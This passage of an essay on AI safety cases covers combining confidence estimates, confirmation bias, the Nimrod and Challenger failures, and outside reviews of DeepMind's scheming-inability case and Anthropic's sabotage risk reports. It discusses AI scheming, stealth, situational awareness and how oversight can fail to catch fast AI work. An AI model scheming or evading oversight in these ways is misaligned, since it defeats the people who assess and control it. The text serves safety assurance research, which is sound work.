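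With invented probabilities between 60% and 90% for the seven components, the product rule gives about 17%. The other rule subtracts the sum of the doubts, 1.5, from 1 and gives −50%, which means only that it guarantees no minimum confidence. To reach 95%, the team would need about 99.3% for every component.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Product rule | Sum-of-doubts rule |
|---|---|---|
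| 99.3% | 95% | At least 95% |
| 97% | 81% | At least 79% |
| 90% | 48% | At least 30% |

Few people could say whether they are 97% or 99.3% sure that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day. Yet changing every component by that 2.3-point difference changes confidence in the top claim by about 14 points. Repeated runs of the simulated panel differed by more than 2.3 points, though the panel was estimating probabilities nearer the middle of the scale, where there is more room to vary.

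A complete safety case has many more components. With 50 independent components at 99.3% confidence each, overall confidence falls to 70%, and the team would need about 99.9% confidence in each to get back to 95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in claims about how people and new technology will behave.

### When the errors share a cause

The components of an argument may fail together. If one overworked team handles both detection and shutdown, it may miss an attack in the same week that it is slow to react. When a claim needs every component to hold, this overlap makes the claim more likely to hold than if the failures were independent. Seven components at 97% each give 81% if they fail independently, but 97% if they all fail on the same occasions, because then there is a failure on only 3% of occasions. The sum-of-doubts rule is safe here because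 the minimum it gives holds however the failures are related.

An argument that relies on backups is weaker if the backups can fail together. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same attack 1% of the time. If the same team trained both on the same examples, that figure may be as high as 10%. An inability claim has the same weakness if it rests on two tests that a capable model would fail for the same reason, such as poor tools.

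A second test is worth most when its result would be surprising if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, express this as

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

where C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence. Suppose that after a model fails one hacking test, an approver is 80% sure that it can't do the attack. An incapable model would certainly fail a second test too. If the second test is nearly a copy of the first, a capable model that failed the first has, say, a 90% chance of failing again, and another failure raises her confidence only to 82%. If the second test uses different tools and a different team, so that a capable model would fail it only 30% of the time, a failure raises her confidence to 93%.

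None of this protects against a shared error in the probabilities. If everyone on the team wants to ship, they may all put each component at 99.3% when the evidence supports 97%. The sum-of-doubts rule allows for components that fail together, but it assumes the estimates are correct, so it then gives a minimum of 95% when the correct minimum is 79%.

Honest errors do less damage because some of them cancel out. If each of the seven estimates were randomly 2.3 points too high or too low, the product would typically be off by about 5 points. If a shared wish to ship made all seven too high by that amount, the product would be off by 14 points. The developer needs estimates from people who don't share that wish, and it should assign different components to different people so that one optimist can't raise all seven estimates.

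### Should anyone calculate a total?

Many safety engineers would rather not quantify confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantified confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Some doubted that a single number could represent the evidence behind a claim.

Graydon and Holloway (2017) made the most detailed criticism of proposed methods for quantifying confidence. They found that supporters usually illustrated the methods with examples rather than testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases, and that some methods gave implausible results. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for fielding a critical system. The objection applies fully to AI, where there is no record of past safety cases that turned out right or wrong.

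Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this. In their method, Assurance 2.0, a team first builds an argument in which the evidence, if good enough, logically supports the top claim. The team then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. If the team has neither refuted a defeater nor accepted it as a minor residual doubt, the claim that the defeater affects and every claim above it are unsupported, whatever the probabilities are. The team combines the probabilities into a total only after settling these doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby think this order and their cautious rules for combining probabilities avoid Graydon and Holloway's objections. Barrett and colleagues would like to see that confirmed.

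Addressing objections before assigning probabilities makes self-serving beliefs harder to hide. Someone who starts with probabilities can give a claim 90% and treat an unanswered objection as part of the remaining 10%. Under Assurance 2.0, she has to answer the objection or sign that she accepts the remaining risk. She can still call a serious doubt minor, but a reviewer can see that judgement.

Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby attach little meaning to the total itself and recommend using it to compare versions of an argument, mainly for less critical systems. One reason is that, under both rules, thoroughness can lower the total. A team that splits a vague claim into ten precise ones, each with a little doubt, gets a lower total than a team that leaves the claim vague and gives it 95% confidence. Assurance 2.0 lets a team correct for this by adjusting the result by hand, but anyone who dislikes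 the total can use the same provision to justify raising it. Barrett and colleagues want explicit limits on such adjustments, or at least written reasons.

The best reply to the critics is that the exercise exposes weak claims even when the total means little. In the seven-day example, the weakest claim, at 60%, was that the developer would detect every novel attack within a day. Attackers try to stay hidden, and some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks. If the team resolved that doubt and raised the figure to 85%, the product would rise from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about whether executives would follow the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. All the inputs are invented, but a team with real ones would learn which doubts to work on first, and that ranking can still be right when errors in the inputs make the total useless.

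Evidence may also contribute little to a high probability. Suppose an officer was 90% sure that a model was harmless before any testing, and 92% sure afterwards. The safety case would show 92%, although the tests added only two points. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby's measures of the weight of evidence compare the probability before and after the evidence. A developer that records both probabilities can see which leaf claims rest on testing and which rest on what the team already thought.

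### What the executive sees

The person who decides on a launch may have an hour to read about the case and no background in safety engineering. If she gets only an overall confidence figure, she can't tell a well-tested claim with one weak component from a collection of guesses. Barrett and colleagues propose a one-page picture with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among scientists and the quantified confidence. In their example the quantified confidence is low, and they think an executive would be right to ask why. They count scientific agreement as high only if the assessors have different incentives, so unanimity within a product team wouldn't be enough.

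The same risk can also sound safer or more dangerous depending on how it is worded. In medicine, patients are more likely to accept a drug when they hear that 90% of people have no side effects than when they hear that 10% do. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend stating the risk rather than its absence, so an executive would read "there is a 19% chance that this argument fails" instead of "we are 81% confident". Nobody seems to have tested whether this wording affects people who approve AI models. A developer could do so by giving two groups of managers the same safety case, with the chance of failure stated in one version and the confidence in the other.

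Averages need similar care. In the human estimates for the ransomware model, a few very bad outcomes pulled the mean above the middle half of the distribution. An executive who saw only the median would expect much less harm. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount, and think experts should estimate the extreme cases separately.

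The picture should also include a pessimistic estimate. If the total is 95% but would fall to 81% if each component were 2.3 percentage points lower, the executive needs both numbers so that she can ask whether the team could tell the two situations apart.

Bloomfield and Rushby add a signed "sentencing statement". In it, an evaluator records that she understands the system, has looked for doubts and has considered her own biases, and she states what evidence would prove her wrong. A person can sign the statement out of habit, but the last item is hard to fake because later readers can check whether that evidence appeared.

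### Setting the threshold first

Assurance 2.0 doesn't say how much confidence is enough. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much safety work each level of risk requires, but frontier AI has no such standard. Barrett and colleagues don't set a figure, and they warn that even 95% confidence could be far too low for a high-risk system.

A developer can get a rough threshold by comparing the gain from a good launch with the loss from a bad one. If the gain is G when the safety claim is true, and the expected loss is L when it is false, launching is better than not launching on average when

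p > L / (L + G)

where p is the probability that the claim is true. If the loss would be 19 times the gain, p has to exceed 95%. If it would be 99 times the gain, p has to exceed 99%. The gain and loss should include what happens to everyone affected, not only to the company. For a catastrophe, the loss may be so large that no estimate people can make would pass, and the developer would need protections that don't depend on the estimate.

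Suppose the team learns that its confidence is 81%. If nobody has set a threshold, someone can now argue that a bad launch would do only four times as much harm as a good one would do good, which gives a threshold of 80%. That argument may be sincere, because losses from AI misuse are hard to estimate and a person who wants to launch will find the lower estimates more convincing. But if the developer had written down "19 times" a month earlier, it would have to explain why its estimate of the harm had fallen by almost four-fifths in the week the confidence estimates came in.

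A safety case needs a fixed claim as well as a confidence number. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can choose between a strong claim held with less confidence and a weaker one held with more. For example, "the model poses no cyber risk" might become "the chance of more than $1 billion in damage is at most 1%". The second claim is better because it is specific enough to dispute. But a team that misses its threshold could change $1 billion to $10 billion and pass without making the model any safer.

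The developer should therefore record the exact claim, the threshold, the method for combining experts' estimates and the rule for combining components before anyone gives an estimate. As with the cut-offs for single estimates, the people giving the probabilities shouldn't know the threshold, since raising each component by a few tenths of a point may be enough to clear it. New information, such as evidence that attackers have found a more damaging use for the model, can justify changing the threshold. Someone outside the launch team should then approve the new threshold, and the executive should see the old one beside it.

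## What can outside reviewers correct that better questions cannot?

Outside reviewers can ask what a safety case is missing and whether each piece of evidence supports the claim above it. A developer can set its threshold in advance, word its questions neutrally and get an honest probability for every leaf claim, and still have a bad safety case, because its own team chose the claims and tests. If the team left out a route to harm, nobody will estimate how likely it is. If they attached the wrong test to a claim, staff could forecast the result perfectly and learn little about the danger.

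Accidents in other industries give good reason to expect such gaps, but there is less evidence that outside review closes them. Reviewers of AI safety cases have found real mistakes, but nobody has measured whether developers make better decisions as a result.

### How an honest author writes a one-sided case

Suppose a release officer has to support the claim that a model can't break into a company's network. She cites twelve tests that the model failed. In another test it nearly succeeded, so she reads that transcript closely and finds that the network was unusually easy to enter. She may be right to discount that test, but she didn't read the twelve failures as closely and missed that a tool had crashed in four of them. Her case looks stronger than it is, even though everything she writes is true.

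Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers it one of the main problems with using safety cases, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Hobbs writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

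Leveson has also suggested that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. Other safety engineers disagree. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post on a professional mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from the same bias. A further post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies submit the same material under both systems, and that assessors seem to approach it in the same way. This is a fair objection to blaming the safety case format, but assessors could be biased under both systems, and the observation comes from one engineer's experience.

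Leveson's most disputed statement is that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper, Wilkinson calls the statement bold. The comparison is weak evidence about safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous whether or not operators write them.

### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

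On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a very hot pipe. It then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case was only about 18 months old. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (2009), known as the Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

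The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated that hazard "tolerable". Confirmation bias can't explain everything that went wrong, since Haddon-Cave also found incompetence and cynicism. He concluded that BAE had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards remained open.

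The Nimrod safety case also had an outside reviewer, a company called QinetiQ, which the ministry's team used as its independent adviser. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base might have caught more than QinetiQ did, but they had no part in the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process and not the substance. He also said that the people writing the cases argued that equipment was safe when they should have examined why it might not be. He had recommended the name "risk case" to remind them to do this. In his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. However, risk cases did not catch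 on, and Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry was among the authorities that considered and rejected them.

### One in 100, or one in 100,000

After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely such a loss was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

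Estimates for the main engines alone varied almost as much:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |

Estimates differed by employer as well as between engineers and managers. The manufacturer's engineers estimated a risk 33 times lower than NASA's engineers did, and an outside consultant gave the most pessimistic estimate. Feynman held his interviews after the accident, so hindsight may have raised some of the figures. But the shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a loss rate of about 1 in 68. The engineers' overall estimate was much closer to that rate than the managers' estimate was.

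Managers relied on the shuttle's record of successful flights, which stood at 24 before Challenger's last mission. If the risk of failure were 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If it were 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance would be almost 100%. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', so it gave little reason to prefer the managers' figure.

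Managers also reinterpreted warnings as reassurance. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. In one case, the erosion was a third as deep as the cut needed to make a seal fail in a test, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

The Marshall engineers at NASA reported to managers whose estimate of the risk of engine failure was more than 300 times lower than the engineers' own. NASA could have learned of the pessimistic view without a better survey, but it had no one who could make the managers defend their estimate.

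### When the reviewer has a side

Outsiders can become biased soon after they acquire a stake in the outcome, as seems to have happened to the negotiators in the experiment by Babcock and colleagues. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether such a bias affects only what people say publicly. Their participants were affiliated with someone who had a stake in a judgement, and later gave private judgements with a clear incentive to be accurate. The private judgements still favoured their side and were consistent with the public ones, so the participants seem to have believed their public judgements.

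Professional reviewers have standards and a reputation to protect, but they may also have worked with a client for years and hope to do so again, so they can't rely on good intentions to stay objective. A developer would do better to choose reviewers who gain nothing from a launch, and to let them form their own view before they read the developer's conclusion.

### Six reviewers, reading separately

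*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total, on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do severe harm by scheming. The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, an approach Leveson recommends to counter the bias of people who write safety cases.

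Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would follow the most confident colleague. Their pooled notes already contained many of the problems they later developed in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more problems. A developer with little time might therefore get much of the benefit by having several specialists read a draft separately for a few days.

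The reviewers then searched for defeaters. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, examined the logic of every step, and criticised each other's work. Others looked up the sources DeepMind had cited. DeepMind had labelled its evidence for one claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison between AI systems and employees, with no formal threat model or worked examples.

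The reviewers also had to define terms that the safety case left unclear. DeepMind hadn't said how bad "severe harm" was, so the reviewers set the threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain services that billions of people use. A survey of DeepMind's staff might never have exposed that ambiguity, because each person could have assumed a different meaning without noticing.

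### More expected if true than if false

The reviewers judged evidence in the same way that the shuttle's record can be judged, by asking whether a result is more expected if a claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio expresses this as

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. A ratio of 1 means that the result is useless for deciding whether the claim is true, and higher ratios mean stronger support. The shuttle's 24 safe flights had a ratio of about 1.3.

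They graded each set of tests on whether it measured the right ability, whether the model had clearly done badly on it, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They chose among five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from DeepMind's tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show the stealth of a top human on these tasks | Moderate |
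| It lacks that degree of stealth in deployment | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the particular situationally aware behaviours that the tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in deployment | Weak |

The safety case depends on its claims about deployment, which had weak support. Repeating the same tests would add little support, because the doubt is about whether their results would hold in deployment.

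The reviewers chose not to publish likelihood ratios because the probabilities were too subjective. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers agree that a harmless model would fail a set of tests 90% of the time. One thinks a dangerous model would fail them only 10% of the time, which gives a ratio of 9. The other thinks it would fail them 60% of the time, for instance because the tasks are unlike real work, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If both start 50% sure that the model is harmless and then see it fail the tests, the first ends up 90% sure and the second 60% sure. Both saw the same results, so a published ratio would depend mostly on which reviewer calculated it.

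The tests also overlapped. Five independent tests, each with a ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, but if all five repeated essentially the same test, the combined ratio would still be 1.5. The reviewers would have had to guess where the combined ratio fell between 1.5 and 7.6.

Their reasons are good, but a word like "weak" has the same fault as the broad options in Anthropic's survey, since readers can't tell whether it means a ratio of 1.2 or 3. Reviewers could instead publish each person's range and explain the disagreement. The two graders found that grading made them examine the evidence from different angles, but didn't find the grades directly useful. They recommend the exercise only if there is time.

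### Arguing the other side

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, each a complete argument, with its own evidence, that the safety case doesn't justify deployment. A counter-case is harder to dismiss than a list of defeaters, because someone who receives a list can answer each defeater separately and never consider whether together they undermine the safety case.

One outside reviewer argued that DeepMind's tests couldn't establish that dangerous abilities were absent. The tests covered a narrow range of situations, and they recorded what the model did on specific tasks, whereas the safety claim was about what it was able to do. Another reviewer challenged DeepMind's reasoning that, because ordinary human oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, an AI would need similar skill to do it. An AI can work faster than an employee and produce more than people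 can realistically check, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once.

To test the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, the reviewers looked for counterexamples and found some in which nobody had needed to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

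The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so it is a weaker example than they suggest. CrowdStrike's loss exceeds the threshold, and one example is enough to refute the "cannot" in DeepMind's claim. Both cases were accidents, so they don't show how often oversight would fail to stop someone who meant to do harm. DeepMind could reasonably revise its claim to say that such harm is rare, but it would then need evidence of how rare.

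The last counter-case was that tests of a model are not enough without evidence about the organisation that builds and runs it. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have to provide both kinds of evidence.

### What a document written at release leaves out

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, find the same gap in AI safety cases generally. In their field, a team starts by listing hazards, then estimates the risks, decides what level is acceptable, and works out how to control them. The safety case reflects that work. An AI developer that starts with test results may never have listed the hazards.

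Outside reviewers also object to arguments that jump from a claim to the evidence. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. A staff member could give an accurate probability for the evidence and still not know whether it supported the claim.

Feakins and colleagues think arguments about organisational and training culture may matter more for more capable AI systems, because a very capable and opaque system leaves people more dependent on a careful organisation. They base this on how other industries work, and haven't tested it on AI developers. Some AI researchers imply instead that such arguments matter only for less capable systems.

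If they are right, a reviewer who arrives just before release can point out missing work but can't replace it. Haddon-Cave shared two safety researchers' concern that reconstructing a safety case years after a team should have written it, while designing the aircraft, is counterproductive. An AI developer could avoid this by asking outsiders to examine its list of hazards before training begins, while the developer can still change the training data or the design.

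### Does a review improve the decision?

The DeepMind review demonstrates a method well, but it is weaker evidence about DeepMind. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. DeepMind cited it in the model's documentation, which supports holding it to those standards. Still, some of the material the reviewers found missing may have existed inside the company. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but there was little contact in between. With closer contact, the reviewers could have asked for the missing documents at the start, or sent the case back.

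The choice of method also affected the findings. Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method the team used. Some of the team's criticisms, such as that the safety case did not follow a particular format for claims and evidence, would matter less to a reviewer who uses another method.

People who set out to show that a system is unsafe may find faults in any safety case, even a sound one. Suppose that half of all safety cases are unsound and that reviewers report important gaps in 95% of those. A report of important gaps then raises the chance that a case is unsound from 50% to 83% if reviewers also report such gaps in 20% of sound cases, but only to 54% if they do so in 80% of them. Nobody knows how often reviewers report important gaps in sound safety cases for AI.

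Safety engineering as a whole has the same lack of evidence. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost, though they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism of safety cases. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool.

Researchers could test outside review by writing 20 short safety cases for invented AI systems, planting a serious flaw in ten, and asking experienced managers which systems they would approve. Half of the managers would also get an outside reviewer's report on each case. If the reports are useful, these managers would reject more of the flawed cases without rejecting many more of the sound ones. A third group could get reports from the developer's own staff, to check whether it matters that the reviewer comes from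 outside.

### What access can reveal

A reviewer with access to a developer's staff can correct beliefs that no survey would have questioned. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an example. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including some about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had only asked how confident Anthropic was in its first answer, both might have gone on believing it.

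METR still had to trust much of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it managed to interview only one, whose account didn't substantially differ. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its models differed in computing power.

By the time METR published its review, it had cut its list of significant issues from six to three and its list of minor ones from 17 to nine, mainly because Anthropic had fixed problems in its report. An outsider who sees only the final review can't tell how much of the change came from the developer's fixes and how much from the reviewer softening its criticism. METR later began publishing reviews of both the original and the revised report, which makes this easier to check.

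Some of the most reassuring evidence in METR's reviews came from public use rather than special access. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. By Feynman's reasoning, a few weeks without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. They are better evidence about capability, because some of the many users would probably have noticed if the model could do far more than the tests suggested.

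### Who decides what the reviewer may publish?

A developer that shares secrets with a reviewer will want some control over what becomes public. METR has accepted different amounts of it.

| METR's review | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Anthropic checked the text before publication, on the informal understanding that this was to protect confidential information |
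| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Anthropic could redact sensitive information and could veto the whole review |
| Risks from AI agents inside four companies, 2026 | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, with no editorial control |

The first two reviews were subject to a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic made no changes to the 2025 review and, METR reports, no redactions to the 2026 one, which it allowed METR to publish. METR says it wants to drop the general veto in future. In its review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR gave each company a private report and then asked what METR could disclose (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

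A veto can affect a review even if the developer never uses it. A reviewer who hopes to publish, and to be invited back, has a reason to soften her criticism before the developer sees it. METR says the publication check in 2025 did not change its conclusions or tone, but outsiders can't confirm that. Its published reviews contain serious criticism, which suggests any softening was limited.

Anthropic also let METR say publicly that it was conducting the 2026 review while the review was still under way. This permission was valuable because, if Anthropic had vetoed the result, people would have known the review existed and could have asked why it never appeared. Without such permission, a developer could commission several reviews and publish only the favorable ones, and the public wouldn't know about the rest.

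Reviewers can also work inside the company. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. An embedded reviewer can see things that no one thought to put in a report, as the Nimrod's ground crews could have, but may also start to see the launch as the developer's staff do. A developer could limit this by rotating embedded reviewers and having them report to outside colleagues who have never met the team.

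Outside review is still partly optional. Zvi points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, has the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. He thinks it should at least do so next time. If the developer or its trustees decide each time whether to invite reviewers, they may skip the reports that most need checking. It would be better to set a rule for when outside review happens before anyone knows what a report contains.

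### Making approvers answerable

Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod accident singled out eight managers and advisers for their part in the safety case. The Ministry of Defence then set up a system of "duty holders", named people who answer for the safety of what they oversee. It seems natural to do the same for AI and tell the person who approves a model that she will be held responsible if it does serious harm.

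Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on accountability and concluded that it improves judgement only in some circumstances. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement. People who know their audience's view tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

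If a release officer answers only to a chief executive who she knows wants to launch, accountability to that executive could make her more biased. It is better for her to answer to an outside reviewer who hasn't yet reached a verdict, provided she knows from the start that she will have to explain her reasoning to him.

Judging approvers by outcomes also works poorly when disasters are rare. Suppose a careless officer approves 20 launches, each with a 1% chance of disaster, and a careful one approves 20 with a 0.1% chance each. The careless officer has an 82% chance of never seeing a disaster, and the careful one has a 98% chance. Their records would usually look identical, and the careless officer might get more praise because she caused fewer delays. If a disaster did happen, it could be on a launch the careful officer approved.

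Judging how officers decided makes more sense than judging the results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people made better judgements when they expected to be assessed on their procedure, but not when they expected to be assessed on results alone. A developer could ask an outsider to pick some past approvals at random, including launches that went well, and check whether the officer read the evidence, recorded the strongest objection and answered it, a check that QinetiQ's adviser would have failed long before the fire.

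Punishing people for bad outcomes could also discourage them from writing down their doubts, since a written doubt looks damning after an accident. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend a no-blame culture in which people treat challenge as healthy and the organisation takes responsibility for the case as its author. Haddon-Cave also wanted people to report problems freely, although he criticised individuals severely. A developer can combine open reporting with individual accountability by protecting staff who record a doubt that turns out to be wrong, and holding them responsible for hiding a doubt or signing something they haven't read. None of the research on accountability involved people approving AI models, so a developer that adopts these rules should check whether its approvers' forecasts become more accurate.
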